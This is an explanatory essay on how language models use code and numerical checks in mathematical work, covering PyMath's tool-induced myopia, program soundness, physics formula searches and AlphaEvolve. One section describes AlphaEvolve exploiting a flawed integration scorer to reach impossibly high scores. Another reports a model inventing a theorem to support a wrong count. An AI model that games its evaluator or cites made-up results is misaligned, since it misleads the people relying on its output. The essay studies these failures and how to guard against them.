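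The logical-gap judge also missed a case of this kind. The problem asks for the smallest C such that x(x − y)(z − x) ≤ C when all three variables lie between 0 and 1. The solution assumed y = z = 1 "without loss of generality" and found a maximum of 0 and a minimum of −4/27. It then answered 4/27, although its calculation gives C = 0. The answer happens to be correct because the expression's maximum is 4/27, at x = 2/3, y = 0 and z = 1, so numerical tests of the final inequality would find no failure.

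Human readers can also miss such errors. Sheng and colleagues praise an o4-mini solution to the triangle problem in which the model used a theorem they had supplied. The model correctly showed that a² + b² + c² ≥ 3 and abc ≤ 1, then concluded that a² + b² + c² + 4abc/3 ≥ 3 + 4/3. The conclusion is true and the arithmetic is right, but the inference is invalid because an upper bound on abc can't give a lower bound on the sum. With 10abc in place of 4abc/3, the same reasoning would give a minimum of 13, but the sum is 12.2 for a triangle with sides 0.8, 0.8 and 1.4.

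## Competition problems where code helps but does not suffice

IneqMath shows how often a right answer comes with a flawed argument, but not whether access to an interpreter makes such flaws more common. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested this in *From Proof to Program* by giving seven models the same competition problems with and without a code interpreter. With the interpreter, the models got more answers right on average, but their written solutions scored slightly lower on three measures of reasoning.

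The researchers call this tool-induced myopia, meaning a model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. For example, it may list cases instead of proving a claim, or stop once the code returns a plausible value. The term does not cover code that crashes, or a model that uses code for an exact calculation and also gives the derivation.

### How the problems were selected

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built a benchmark called PyMath from problems where Python is useful but isn't enough to solve them. They started with 3,472 problems from four existing collections and had GPT-5 judge whether Python would help with each one and whether Python alone would be enough. They kept the 1,679 problems that met only the first condition. About 86% of these come from Omni-Math, a collection of olympiad problems rated from 1 to 10 for difficulty. The researchers took only Omni-Math problems rated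 5 or higher. They used 1,000 of the 1,679 problems for evaluation and the rest for training.

One of the problems asks for all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. A program can test many sets but not all of them, because there are infinitely many. The earlier problem about the least common multiple of r and 700 probably doesn't belong in this category, because a loop over the divisors of 7000 solves it completely.

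To check GPT-5's selection, two of the researchers labelled 40 random questions themselves. Both agreed with GPT-5 on 76.2% of the questions where it had labelled code as useful but not sufficient, which matches 16 out of 21. So perhaps a quarter of PyMath's problems are borderline or don't belong there.

### The four measures

Final-answer accuracy is the share of problems that a model answers correctly. The other three measures cover only solutions with the right answer, because they are meant to assess the reasoning separately from accuracy.

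To determine the win rate, GPT-5 compared two solutions to the same problem, one written with the interpreter and one without, presented in random order. It scored each solution from 0 to 5 on four kinds of error: faulty logic, unproved or wrong assumptions, unsuitable strategy (which the paper calls "creativity"), and algebra or arithmetic mistakes. The solution with the lower average score won.

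To calculate the miss rate, GPT-5 split a reference solution into small steps and counted how many were missing from the model's solution. If the model's solution contains six of ten reference steps, the miss rate is 40%. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that a valid solution that takes a different approach also misses steps.

The last measure uses a process reward model, which scores a solution step by step, like one of the reward models in T1. This one has 7 billion parameters, and its training data included about 800,000 labelled steps. It can score whether a step looks right without the reference solution, but it may fail to detect that a code output has replaced a derivation.

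### More right answers, slightly weaker arguments

| Model | Right answer, no tool (%) | Right answer, tool (%) | Steps missing, no tool (%) | Steps missing, tool (%) | Solution with tool preferred (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 45.7 | 49.9 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 48.1 | 49.9 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 45.5 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 44.0 |
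| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 40.9 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 50.9 | 52.8 | 58.6 |
| Average | 37.8 | 43.3 | 46.2 | 48.8 | 47.6 |

The average gain in accuracy is 5.5 points, far below the 31.6 points that Tong and colleagues found on algorithmic tasks, which consist mostly of calculation. Most of the gain comes from two models, o4-mini (19.3 points) and Claude Opus 4 (12.5 points). The other five gained 1.3 points on average.

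The average score from the process reward model fell from 76.7% to 71.1%. This score is an unreliable way to compare different models, because without the tool GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.0% and GPT-5 only 57.5%. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues note that such reward models are unreliable on long, self-correcting solutions, and they use the scores mainly to compare the two versions of the same model.

According to the paper's abstract, models without the tool win "up to 41.5% more often". This figure comes from GPT-4.1-mini alone. GPT-5 preferred GPT-4.1-mini's solution without the tool in 58.6% of comparisons and the one with it in 41.4%, a difference of 17.2 percentage points. The 41.5% comes from dividing the two shares (58.6/41.4 is about 1.415). Averaged over all seven models, the split is 52.4% to 47.6%, so solutions without the tool won about 10% more often.

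The preference went the other way for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models whose accuracy improved most. GPT-5 slightly preferred o4-mini's solutions with the tool (50.9%) and clearly preferred Claude Opus 4's (58.6%). If each comparison requires a right answer both with and without the tool, there are at most 287 comparisons for GPT-4.1-mini, 280 for Claude Opus 4 and 675 for GPT-5. At those sample sizes, the preferences for these three models are probably real, but those for the other four could be chance.

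### Fewer slips in algebra, more gaps in logic

GPT-5 also labeled the types of error in each solution that reached the right answer. With the interpreter, algebra and arithmetic errors became less common, while errors of logic, assumption and strategy became more common in nearly all the models. The share of solutions without any error fell. Because these figures measure how often each type of error occurred, not its share of all errors, the drop in arithmetic errors can't by itself explain the rise in logic errors.

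However, the judge's definition of a logic error includes "unjustified leaps", so replacing a derivation with code output counts as a logic error even if everything the solution states is true. The shift in error types and the rise in missing steps therefore partly measure the same omissions.

*SymCode*, by Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues, seems to report the opposite. It concludes that writing solutions as SymPy scripts shifts failures from hidden logical fallacies towards visible programming errors. But it counts the causes of wrong answers, while Fatahi Bayat and colleagues looked for faults in solutions with correct answers. Scripts can contain fewer logical mistakes that change the answer and still not show why the answer is correct. "Visible" also overstates the shift, because SymCode's most common failure was misreading the problem, which need not produce an error message.

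### How strong is the evidence for myopia?

An answer can be correct even if the solution omits the derivation. Contestants on the AIME, one of the four sources, submit only a whole number, and someone who wants that number may not care about a proof. The omission matters when a student wants to learn from the solution, or when a reader has no reference answer and must judge the result by the argument.

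The difference in missing steps is also small. Even without the tool, solutions with correct answers omitted 46.2% of the reference steps, presumably in part because the models took other routes or wrote briefly. With the tool, they omitted 2.6 percentage points more, or about half a step in a 20-step reference solution.

Some of that difference could come from which problems the models solved. o4-mini solved 644 problems with the tool and 451 without it, so at least 193 of the 644 were problems it had failed without the tool. These were probably harder, with more steps to omit. If the miss rate covers all correct answers in each condition, it could rise even if the tool did not change the reasoning. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1-mini solved slightly fewer problems with the tool and its miss rate still rose by 4.2 points.

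The researchers also grouped the solutions by the number of tool calls. For most models, the judge preferred the solution without the tool more often as the number of calls rose, and the miss rate generally rose as well. The researchers interpret this as myopia getting worse with heavier use. But models choose when to run code, so this pattern may instead arise because they run more of it on problems for which they can't find an argument. The length and complexity of the code did not correlate significantly with the miss rate.

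GPT-5 selected the problems, compared the solutions and labelled the errors, and it was also one of the seven models tested. To check its judgements, two of the researchers read 70 solutions. For each model, they took the solutions that had the right answer, lost the comparison and contained an error according to the process reward model, then read the ten with the highest miss rate. They found myopia in 38 of the 70 (54.3%).

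This result supports the claim that the behaviour exists, but it gives little evidence of how common it is. The sample contained the most suspicious solutions, and almost half of them did not show the behaviour. The researchers did not examine less suspicious solutions or solutions written without the tool, so there is no base rate for comparison.

The audit also listed phrases that tend to precede a missing argument, such as "one numerically finds" and "let's double-check with code". These phrases are only a hint, because a solution may mention a check with code and then give a proof anyway. GPT-5 usually replaced derivations with code output without indicating it.

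### When a finite search is a proof

A brute-force search can be a full proof if an argument shows that it covers every case that could matter. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues list brute-force search among the symptoms of myopia, but their example with six consecutive integers needs only a few more lines to become a full proof.

Gemini 2.5 Flash called the numbers n, n + 1, …, n + 5 and first worked by hand. It considered only the case in which the two largest numbers form the pair on the right, and found n = 6, where 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. A Python script then tested all the pairings for each n up to some bound and found two more solutions:

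- n = 1, where 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 4 × 5
- n = 2, where 2 × 5 + 3 × 6 = 4 × 7

The code exposed a case missing from the written argument. The model's conclusion was that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". They are the only solutions, but the written argument doesn't explain why a larger n could not work.

Such a reason is easy to find. The left side is the sum of two products made from four of the numbers. This sum is smallest when the four are the smallest available and the smallest is paired with the largest, which gives

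n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2) = 2n² + 6n + 2.

The right side is at most (n + 4)(n + 5) = n² + 9n + 20. A solution therefore requires 2n² + 6n + 2 ≤ n² + 9n + 20, which simplifies to (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0. So n can be at most 6, and a program needs to test only six sets:

```python
from itertools import permutations
print([n for n in range(1, 7)
       if any(a*b + c*d == e*f
              for a, b, c, d, e, f in permutations(range(n, n + 6)))])
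# [1, 2, 6]
```

Together, the inequality and the output prove the answer. With `range(1, 6)`, the program would have printed [1, 2] and missed the last solution. With `range(1, 1000)`, it would have printed the right list, but this would not have been a proof without the inequality.

A search can miss a solution even after checking a very large number of cases. Suppose someone asks whether 61y² + 1 is ever a perfect square for a positive whole number y. A program that tests every y up to 100 million finds no solution. The smallest solution is y = 226,153,980, for which 61y² + 1 is the square of 1,766,319,049.

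Checking a few cases can sometimes prove a claim about infinitely many numbers because the results repeat. The last digit of a square depends only on the last digit of the number being squared, so squaring the digits 0 to 9 is enough to prove that no square ends in 7.

### An optimum and a pattern

A solution to a maximization problem needs an example that reaches the maximum and an argument that nothing exceeds it. Code is often better at finding the example. In another PyMath problem, a "lame king" moves like a chess king but can't move straight up or down. It starts in the top-left corner of a 7-by-7 board and may not revisit a cell. The goal is to find the maximum number of cells it can visit.

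o4-mini correctly answered 43. For the upper limit, it wrote an inequality that only shows that visiting all 49 cells would take at least 7 moves, then asserted that a "sharper" count gives 43. For the example, it referred to a path that a backtracking computer search could find and printed only parts of one.

The upper limit holds because every move takes the king to a neighbouring column, so it alternates between odd and even columns. The three even columns have 21 cells. Since the king starts in an odd column, it can visit at most one more odd-column cell than even-column cells, so it visits at most 22 + 21 = 43 cells.

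To visit 43 cells, the king can zigzag down columns 1 and 2, visiting (1,1), (1,2), (2,1), (2,2) and so on to (7,2), where the first number is the row. It then zigzags up columns 3 and 4, down columns 5 and 6, and finishes at (7,7). A program can easily check that this path is legal. But a search that stops after finding a 43-cell path proves only that 43 is possible, unless it has ruled out every longer path.

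In a third problem, Claude Opus 4 relied on a pattern. A set of at least two points is overdetermined here if a nonzero polynomial passes through all of them and has a degree at least two lower than the number of points. Three points on a line are an example, as long as the line isn't vertical or the horizontal axis. The task is to find the largest number of overdetermined subsets that a set of n points can have without being overdetermined itself.

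After several failed attempts at code, the model found sets that reached 2ⁿ⁻¹ − n for n = 2, 3 and 4, and set out to verify the pattern. The three values are 0, 1 and 4, which also fit (n − 2)². The formulas first differ at n = 5, where they give 11 and 9.

The general example has n − 1 points at height 1, with different horizontal positions, and one point at another height and horizontal position. Any two or more of the points at height 1 form an overdetermined set, because the constant polynomial 1 passes through them, and there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − n ways to choose them. No set that includes the remaining point is overdetermined. The computer experiments leave open whether some other arrangement does better.

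The model also made a mistake in its code or its reading of the problem. For n = 3, it counted the points (0, 0) and (2, 0) as overdetermined because both have height 0, but the only constant polynomial through them is 0, which the problem excludes. The count of 1 was still correct because moving both points to height 1 gives a valid example.

### Two remedies and their costs

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two ways to reduce myopia in GPT-4.1. They first added a sentence to the prompt that asks the model to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. They also trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

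In each pair, the preferred response was a correct solution generated with the extra sentence in the prompt. GPT-4.1 made the other response by rewriting part of this solution to rely on the code's output and skip some of the reasoning. The rewrite had to keep the same intermediate and final results, so the two responses differed only in how they used the code.

| GPT-4.1 version | Right answer (%) | Steps missing (%) | Preferred to ordinary tool version (%) | Process reward score (%) |
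|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No tool | 24.6 | 48.1 | 54.4 | 88.6 |
| Tool | 27.0 | 49.9 | – | 85.9 |
| Tool and extra sentence | 25.1 | 49.4 | 52.7 | 82.9 |
| Tool and training | 27.6 | 46.6 | 58.2 | 83.3 |

With the extra sentence, the model gave 19 fewer right answers out of 1,000, which removed most of the benefit of the interpreter. It is doubtful that the sentence improved reasoning. The paper describes an increase in the win rate from 45.6% to 52.7%, but the two figures are for different opponents. The ordinary tool version won 45.6% of comparisons with the model without the tool, while the version with the extra sentence won 52.7% against the ordinary tool version. With at most 251 comparisons, 52.7% could differ from an even 50% by chance.

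Training worked better. It added only six right answers, too few to rule out chance, but it lowered the miss rate by 3.3 points and won 58.2% of comparisons with the ordinary tool version. However, in both cases the process reward score fell below that of the ordinary tool version. Training also requires preference data and access to fine-tuning, and it was tested on only one model.

It is also unclear whether the trained model reasons differently or only writes differently. The instructions for the rejected responses suggested phrases such as "the computation suggests", so the model could learn to avoid them and write out more steps. That would still help readers if the extra steps are valid.

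### Sound and unsound programs

The comparisons on PyMath concern the text around the code. Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025), in *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, looked at the programs themselves. They gave five models word problems from ASDiv, a grade-school collection from which they removed the simplest questions, and tested three of the models on the 500-problem subset of MATH as well. They sorted the resulting programs into six categories, three of which they called grounded in mathematics:

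- programs that call a library function for a mathematical concept, such as the greatest common divisor
- programs that need only basic operations
- programs that implement such a function from scratch

The other three are brute-force searches, disorganised programs whose steps don't fit together, and programs with "no logic", which return a result without computing it. The published version, *Evaluating Intermediate Reasoning of Code-Assisted Large Language Models for Mathematics*, calls this a distinction between sound and unsound reasoning.

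The researchers labelled 300 ASDiv programs by hand and used 210 of them to train a simple classifier. It uses only structural features of a program, such as the number of function calls, loops and unused variables. On the other 90 programs, it agreed with the human labels 81% of the time, compared with 73% for OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers then ran the classifier on all the programs. For three of the categories, the table gives the share of unsound programs and the accuracy.

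| Model and problems | Unsound programs (%) | Library call, right (%) | Brute force, right (%) | No logic, right (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ASDiv | 7 | 91.5 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ASDiv | 14 | 90.5 | 77.7 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4, ASDiv | 26 | 86.0 | 68.4 | 63.6 |
| StarCoder2-15B, ASDiv | 29 | 48.0 | 47.6 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ASDiv | 43 | 35.7 | 53.7 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | – | 48.6 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
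| GPT-4o-mini, MATH | – | 56.5 | 48.6 | 56.8 |
| StarCoder2-15B, MATH | – | 10.0 | 25.0 | 46.1 |

On the harder MATH problems, the share of programs with library calls fell to about half, while the shares of brute-force and no-logic programs roughly doubled. The classifier that labelled the programs was trained only on ASDiv programs, so it may make more mistakes on MATH. Even on ASDiv, it identified only 16% of the disorganised programs.

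Unsound programs were often as accurate as sound ones, and sometimes more accurate. Some of the 100% scores come from very few programs, but the pattern is clear for the weaker models. Comparing final answers would therefore not distinguish sound programs from unsound ones.

One program in the annotation guidelines gives the least common multiple of 3 and 2:

```python
def solution():
    x = 6  # lcm of 3 and 2
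    return x
```

The answer is right, but the model worked it out while writing the program, and Python only returned the stored number. Running the program doesn't check the calculation, because Python would have returned 5 if the model had written 5.

The researchers also labelled a less obviously unsound program as having no logic. It computes the least common multiple of 4 and 13 as `4 * 13`, with a comment explaining that the two numbers are coprime (they share no factor above 1). That reason is valid and 52 is correct, but the classification ignores comments, and the code doesn't test whether the numbers are coprime. With 4 and 6, the same method would give 24 instead of 12.

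The label also fits brute force poorly in some cases. This loop finds the same answer without using any theory:

```python
n = 1
while n % 4 != 0 or n % 13 != 0:
    n += 1
print(n)   # 52
```

The program tests every positive integer in order and stops at the first one divisible by both 4 and 13, so the result must be the smallest. This is a proof by the standard for finite searches, although the classification would count the program as unsound.

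Even a sound type of program, such as one with library calls, can apply the wrong mathematics. Al-Khalili and colleagues examined 20 programs with library calls by Llama 3.1 and StarCoder2 to find out why these models did badly with them. In 18 programs, the model had used the wrong mathematical concept, and in the other two it had copied information from the question incorrectly. Llama 3.1 also wrote code for the greatest common divisor when the question asked for the least common multiple, and vice versa.

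## Numerical checks on new research formulas

Most of the experiments so far compared a model's answer with a known one. A new research formula has no answer key, but a program can often calculate particular values of the same quantity by another method.

### The radiation from a cosmic string

Cosmic strings are hypothetical line-like defects from the early universe. A vibrating loop of string would emit gravitational waves at whole-number multiples of a base frequency, and physicists want to know the power at each multiple. Robert Scherrer describes work on this problem in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). Earlier attempts by people and models had produced only approximations for high frequencies and partial solutions for odd multiples.

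Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026), in *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery*, looked for an exact formula with Gemini Deep Think, a Google model for long mathematical reasoning. For a common type of loop, the power at the Nth multiple is a known factor times the integral

I(N, α) = ∫ f(e₁) f(e₂) dΩ, where f(t) = (1 − (−1)ᴺ cos(Nπt))/(1 − t²).

The integral runs over all directions in space. The numbers e₁ and e₂ are the cosines of the angles between each direction and two fixed lines separated by an angle α. When t is 1 or −1, the numerator and denominator of f are both 0. The integral is still finite for whole-number N, but these points make numerical integration delicate and cause the usual series expansions to fail.

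### How the search tested candidate formulas

The system built a tree of partial solutions. Each node held a formula and a Python function that computed a value from N and α. A program compared this value with a high-precision numerical integral at random parameters and used the absolute difference as the score. When a function crashed or returned an inaccurate value, the model received the error message and the size of the discrepancy. The search divided its effort between branches with good scores and branches it had explored less.

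One ingredient of the final solution shows what such a comparison looks like. For N = 1, the average of f between −1 and 1 should equal (γ + ln 2π − Ci(2π))/2, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.5772, and Ci is a standard function called the cosine integral. This program calculates both sides:

```python
from mpmath import quad, cos, ci, log, euler, pi
f = lambda t: (1 + cos(pi*t))/(1 - t**2)
print(quad(f, [-1, 1], method='gauss-legendre')/2)   # about 1.21883
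print((euler + log(2*pi) - ci(2*pi))/2)              # about 1.21883
```

The search explored about 600 candidates, and the program rejected more than 80% of them. Brenner and colleagues attribute the rejections to algebra errors and numerical trouble, but don't give separate counts. The difference between the two causes matters because cancellation can make a correct formula fail, as it did with the sinh identity. Three of the six methods that the system found expand f in powers of t, which requires the power series of the cosine. At N = 20, this series has terms near 10²⁶ that must cancel to leave a number between −1 and 1. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, rounding alone can cause errors of around ten billion.

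For N below about 15, all six methods agreed with the numerical integral roughly equally well. At N = 20, one of the power-series methods failed completely. The program could therefore accept or reject that method depending on which values of N it drew and how many digits the function used. For this reason, the model's code in one printed solution works with at least 60 digits.

The score also couldn't show whether the model had found a formula, because a Python function that integrated numerically would have matched the reference values too. The prompt therefore asked for an analytical formula in closed form. Once the model had found one method, the researchers added an instruction not to use it again, which led it to the other methods.

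The most elegant method expands f in Gegenbauer polynomials. To find each coefficient, one integrates the product of f, one of these polynomials, and 1 − t². The factor 1 − t² cancels the denominator of f, which avoids division by zero.

### What the numerical agreement left open

The version of this solution found by the search still contained an infinite sum. A researcher started a new session with a larger version of Deep Think and asked it to check the proofs and look for simplifications. By comparing two of the methods, the model found a way to replace the infinite sum for each coefficient with a finite one. The paper's abstract calls the discovery autonomous, but Brenner and colleagues describe this step as a handoff between people and AI.

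In the same session, the model found that a method for calculating coefficients one after another had left out a factor of 4j + 1, where j is the coefficient's index. For j = 1 this factor is 5, so a program that followed the written recurrence should have failed the numerical test badly. The researchers don't explain how the error survived. The Python function may have been right and the written derivation wrong, since the search scored only the function.

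Numerical comparison was more useful when the researchers asked for an approximation for large N. The first version kept only the leading term and didn't agree well enough with the calculated values, so they asked for the next term. Further prompting led to

I(N, α) ≈ (4π/sin²α) × [γ + ln(Nπ sin α) + cos α ln tan(α/2)].

Keeping only γ + ln(Nπ) in the brackets still gives a result about 27% too large at N = 1,000 and α = 30°. The percentage error shrinks slowly as N increases because the missing part is constant and the logarithm grows slowly.

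The full approximation also has a limited range. At N = 10 and α = 10° it gives a negative number, although f is never negative and the integral must be positive. The formula describes what happens at a fixed angle as N increases, so this result doesn't contradict it. But anyone who applies the formula has to know how large N must be for the angle they are using, and a few successful comparisons at wider angles would not reveal the failure at 10°.

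The printed derivation contains a slip that no test of the final formula could catch. One line should add a term beginning π/sin²(α/2) to another beginning π/cos²(α/2), but it has 2π instead of π in both terms. The next line has the correct total. Someone who wants a proof has to check these lines, and also check that the series converge and that the steps are valid for every whole number N, because agreement at sampled values can't settle those questions.

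When a formula disagrees with a numerical result, the numerical result may be wrong. *A Closed-Form Expression for the Gravitational Radiation Rate from Cosmic Strings* compares an exact formula with published numerical results. Where they disagreed, the cause was numerical error in the earlier work.

### A routine check on symbolic integrals

Some particle physics software now includes this kind of comparison as a standard function. *SubTropica* (Giroux, Mizera and Salvatori, 2026) presents a Mathematica package that finds exact formulas for Feynman integrals, which physicists use to calculate how particles interact. The package was developed with help from Claude Opus models at every stage, including the coding. An independent numerical check can catch errors in that code as well as in the mathematics.

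Many Feynman integrals are infinite in four dimensions. Physicists therefore calculate them in 4 − 2ε dimensions and expand the result in powers of ε, where the infinities appear as terms such as 1/ε. The package's checking function, `STVerify`, works as follows:

1. It chooses numbers for the masses and momenta, known as a kinematic point. It looks for a Euclidean point, where the integrand doesn't change sign and numerical integration is easier.
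2. A separate program, normally pySecDec, integrates numerically at that point.
3. Another program evaluates the symbolic formula at the same point.
4. `STVerify` compares the coefficients of each power of ε and passes the result if the relative differences are within 10⁻³, or 0.1%.

In one printed example, the largest relative error was about 10⁻⁵, a hundred times smaller than the default tolerance. For the same diagram, with its two momentum variables set to −7/31 and −43/89, the numerical program returned

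0.3333/ε³ + 4.155/ε² + 32.36/ε + 183.7.

This result shows why the comparison goes order by order, since comparing each coefficient separately exposes a missing term immediately. If a program instead set ε to 0.01 and compared the totals, the four terms would be 333,300, 41,550, 3,236 and 183.7. Leaving the last term out of the symbolic formula would change the total by only 0.05%, and the formula would pass.

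The function tests one kinematic point by default, but users can ask for several. As with other spot-checks, a near-identity can still pass.

Giroux and colleagues also describe an error that a numerical check would catch. The integral of 1/(1 − x + xy²), with x and y both from 0 to 1, equals π²/4, or about 2.47. The package's integration engine gets this value if it integrates over x first. If a user calls the engine directly and integrates over y first, it reaches a polynomial that it can't split into linear factors. By default, it prints warnings, drops the contribution and returns 0. Even a rough estimate rules out 0, because the integrand is at least 1 everywhere in the square. The package's main function avoids the problem by looking for a valid integration order first.

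Some errors could affect both sides of the comparison. When a polynomial in the integrand has terms of both signs, the integral may have infinities that come from inside the region of integration. SubTropica checks for them only at the boundary. Giroux and colleagues note that pySecDec and FIESTA, another numerical program that `STVerify` can use, have the same weakness. Agreement between the two results would then be weak evidence that no infinities were missed. Detecting them requires a different and much slower analysis, and the current package doesn't handle these cases.

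### When a search exploits the scorer

Flaws in a numerical scorer matter more when a program searches for the highest possible score. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, and an evaluator scores what they produce. The higher-scoring programs become the starting point for the next round, so programs whose scores are inflated by a flaw in the evaluator can spread.

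The first problem they tried concerns how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. For a non-negative function f and a shift t, the overlap is the integral of f(x)f(x + t) over x. The score is the smallest overlap for shifts from 0 to 1, divided by the square of the integral of f. A function equal to 1 from 0 to 2 and 0 elsewhere has a smallest overlap of 1 and an integral of 2, so it scores 1/4. Mathematicians had already proved that the best possible score lies between 0.37 and 0.411.

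The researchers let AlphaEvolve propose any function and calculated the integrals numerically. It always ended up with highly irregular functions that exploited the integration method and received impossibly high scores. The paper doesn't print one of these functions, but an invented example shows how such an error can arise. Suppose a scorer estimates the integral of f by averaging its values at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, and the search proposes

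f(x) = 0.01 + sin²(100πx).

The sine is 0 at every sampled point, so the sampled average is 0.01, while the true average is 0.51. The score divides by the square of the average, so it comes out 2,601 times too large even if the scorer calculates the overlap correctly.

Georgiev and colleagues didn't repair this experiment, but they write that they would now restrict the search to bounded step functions with steps of fixed width, a setup that improved the known bounds on the related problems they tried. Step functions remove the weakness because a program can calculate their integrals exactly. If the steps have equal width and a whole number of them fits into a length of 1, the overlap changes linearly between shifts by whole steps, so its minimum occurs at one of those shifts. The program then has only finitely many sums to compare. Using fractions for the heights also avoids rounding error.

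Another problem was to find a function whose last change of sign came as early as possible. The researchers used a fast scorer with floating-point arithmetic, which they describe as leaky, and a slower one with exact fractions. The functions were polynomials multiplied by a factor that is always positive, so only the polynomial could change sign. If the polynomial's coefficients are fractions, an exact method can count its roots in any interval, including any that sampling would miss.

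*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) explains more clearly how to turn an approximate numerical solution into an exact bound. The bound is on ω, the exponent that describes how quickly the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices grows with n. AlphaEvolve improved an optimisation program that searches for a low upper bound on ω in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. A separate program then rounds the solution to fractions and recalculates the bound in exact arithmetic. Logarithms of fractions usually aren't fractions, so the program replaces each one with a fraction rounded in the direction that keeps the bound valid, as in interval arithmetic. Rounding errors in the search therefore don't affect the validity of the final bound.

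Small test cases may not reveal the need for this extra step. *NeuralCert* (2026), which describes a system for certifying extremal constructions, lists the defects found while comparing its floating-point and exact calculations. All but one were silent disagreements that appeared only in larger or numerically harder cases.

Sometimes an approximate result is enough because a theorem guarantees that an exact solution exists nearby. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. In floating-point arithmetic, the spheres may overlap very slightly. The researchers penalised overlaps, and once the total penalty was below about 10⁻²⁰, they could prove that an exact arrangement existed close to the computed one.

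A well-designed scorer can also expose a human error. Georgiev and colleagues studied polynomials of degree n whose zeros add up to 0. They compared the sum of the fourth powers of the zeros' absolute values with the same sum for the critical points, which are the zeros of the derivative. They believed the sum for the critical points could be as large as (n − 2)/n times the sum for the zeros, or 60% of it when n = 5. AlphaEvolve's examples suggested a maximum of about 54.3% for n = 5. The polynomial (x − 3)²(x + 2)³ reaches that value. Its critical points are 3, −2, −2 and 1, so the ratio is 114/210.

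The researchers' estimate required all the zeros to be real and have the same absolute value. Five such numbers can't add up to 0 unless all of them are 0. The researchers had overlooked this, but the scorer enforced the problem's condition that the zeros add up to 0. The search didn't prove that no polynomial exceeds 54.3%, but another mathematician did after the paper's first release.

AlphaEvolve does not provide that kind of argument. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) makes mathematicians responsible for it and for designing scorers that measure the intended property.

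### An exact number from an invented theorem

*RIEMANN-BENCH* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that no scorer could have helped much with. The paper's private benchmark contains 25 research-level problems. The researchers gave seven models from late 2025 and early 2026 a Python interpreter and a search tool, and ran each model 100 times on every problem. The best two models solved 6%.

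One problem involves structures built from Hahn series, which resemble power series but can have any real numbers as exponents. Each structure combines finitely many basic building blocks, which are modules constructed from these series, and it breaks down into such blocks in only one way. The problem is to count the structures that satisfy three conditions, treating two as the same if they differ only in how their elements are labelled.

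In the failed answer printed in the paper, the model replaced this setting with a theory of "generalized scales" that doesn't apply. It treated two of the conditions as the definition of a "basic scale" and misread the third. It then cited a nonexistent classification theorem by "M. Getz" and used it to get 2²⁹⁹. Garre and colleagues report that this is wrong by orders of magnitude, but keep the correct answer private.

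Python can calculate 2²⁹⁹ exactly, as a 91-digit number, and a second program or an algebra system would return the same digits. These checks would show that the model had calculated the power correctly, but the error was in the claim that this power counts the modules. The checks would not show whether the theorem exists.

Searching for the theorem would have been the simplest independent test. If neither the paper nor the result turned up, the model would have had to prove the theorem or drop it. A failed search removes the only support the model gave for the theorem, though it doesn't prove the theorem false.

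Listing small cases, as with the pairing formula, could have provided direct evidence. A simpler classification gives an example. A finite abelian group is a set with an addition-like operation in which order doesn't matter, and it also breaks down into basic pieces. Suppose a model invents a theorem that there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ different abelian groups with 2ⁿ elements. For n = 300 this gives 2²⁹⁹, and Python would calculate it without complaint. Listing the groups for small n quickly exposes the error:

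| n | Actual number of groups | Invented formula |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 |

The invented formula counts the same pieces again when they appear in a different order. For n = 300, it gives 2²⁹⁹, or about 10⁹⁰, while the correct number is about 9.3 × 10¹⁵.

For the benchmark problem, a comparable test would replace the conditions with smaller versions and list the permitted modules directly. The list would have to come from the original definitions, not from the model's account of "generalized scales". To check the benchmark's own answers, two experts solved each problem without first seeing the author's solution.
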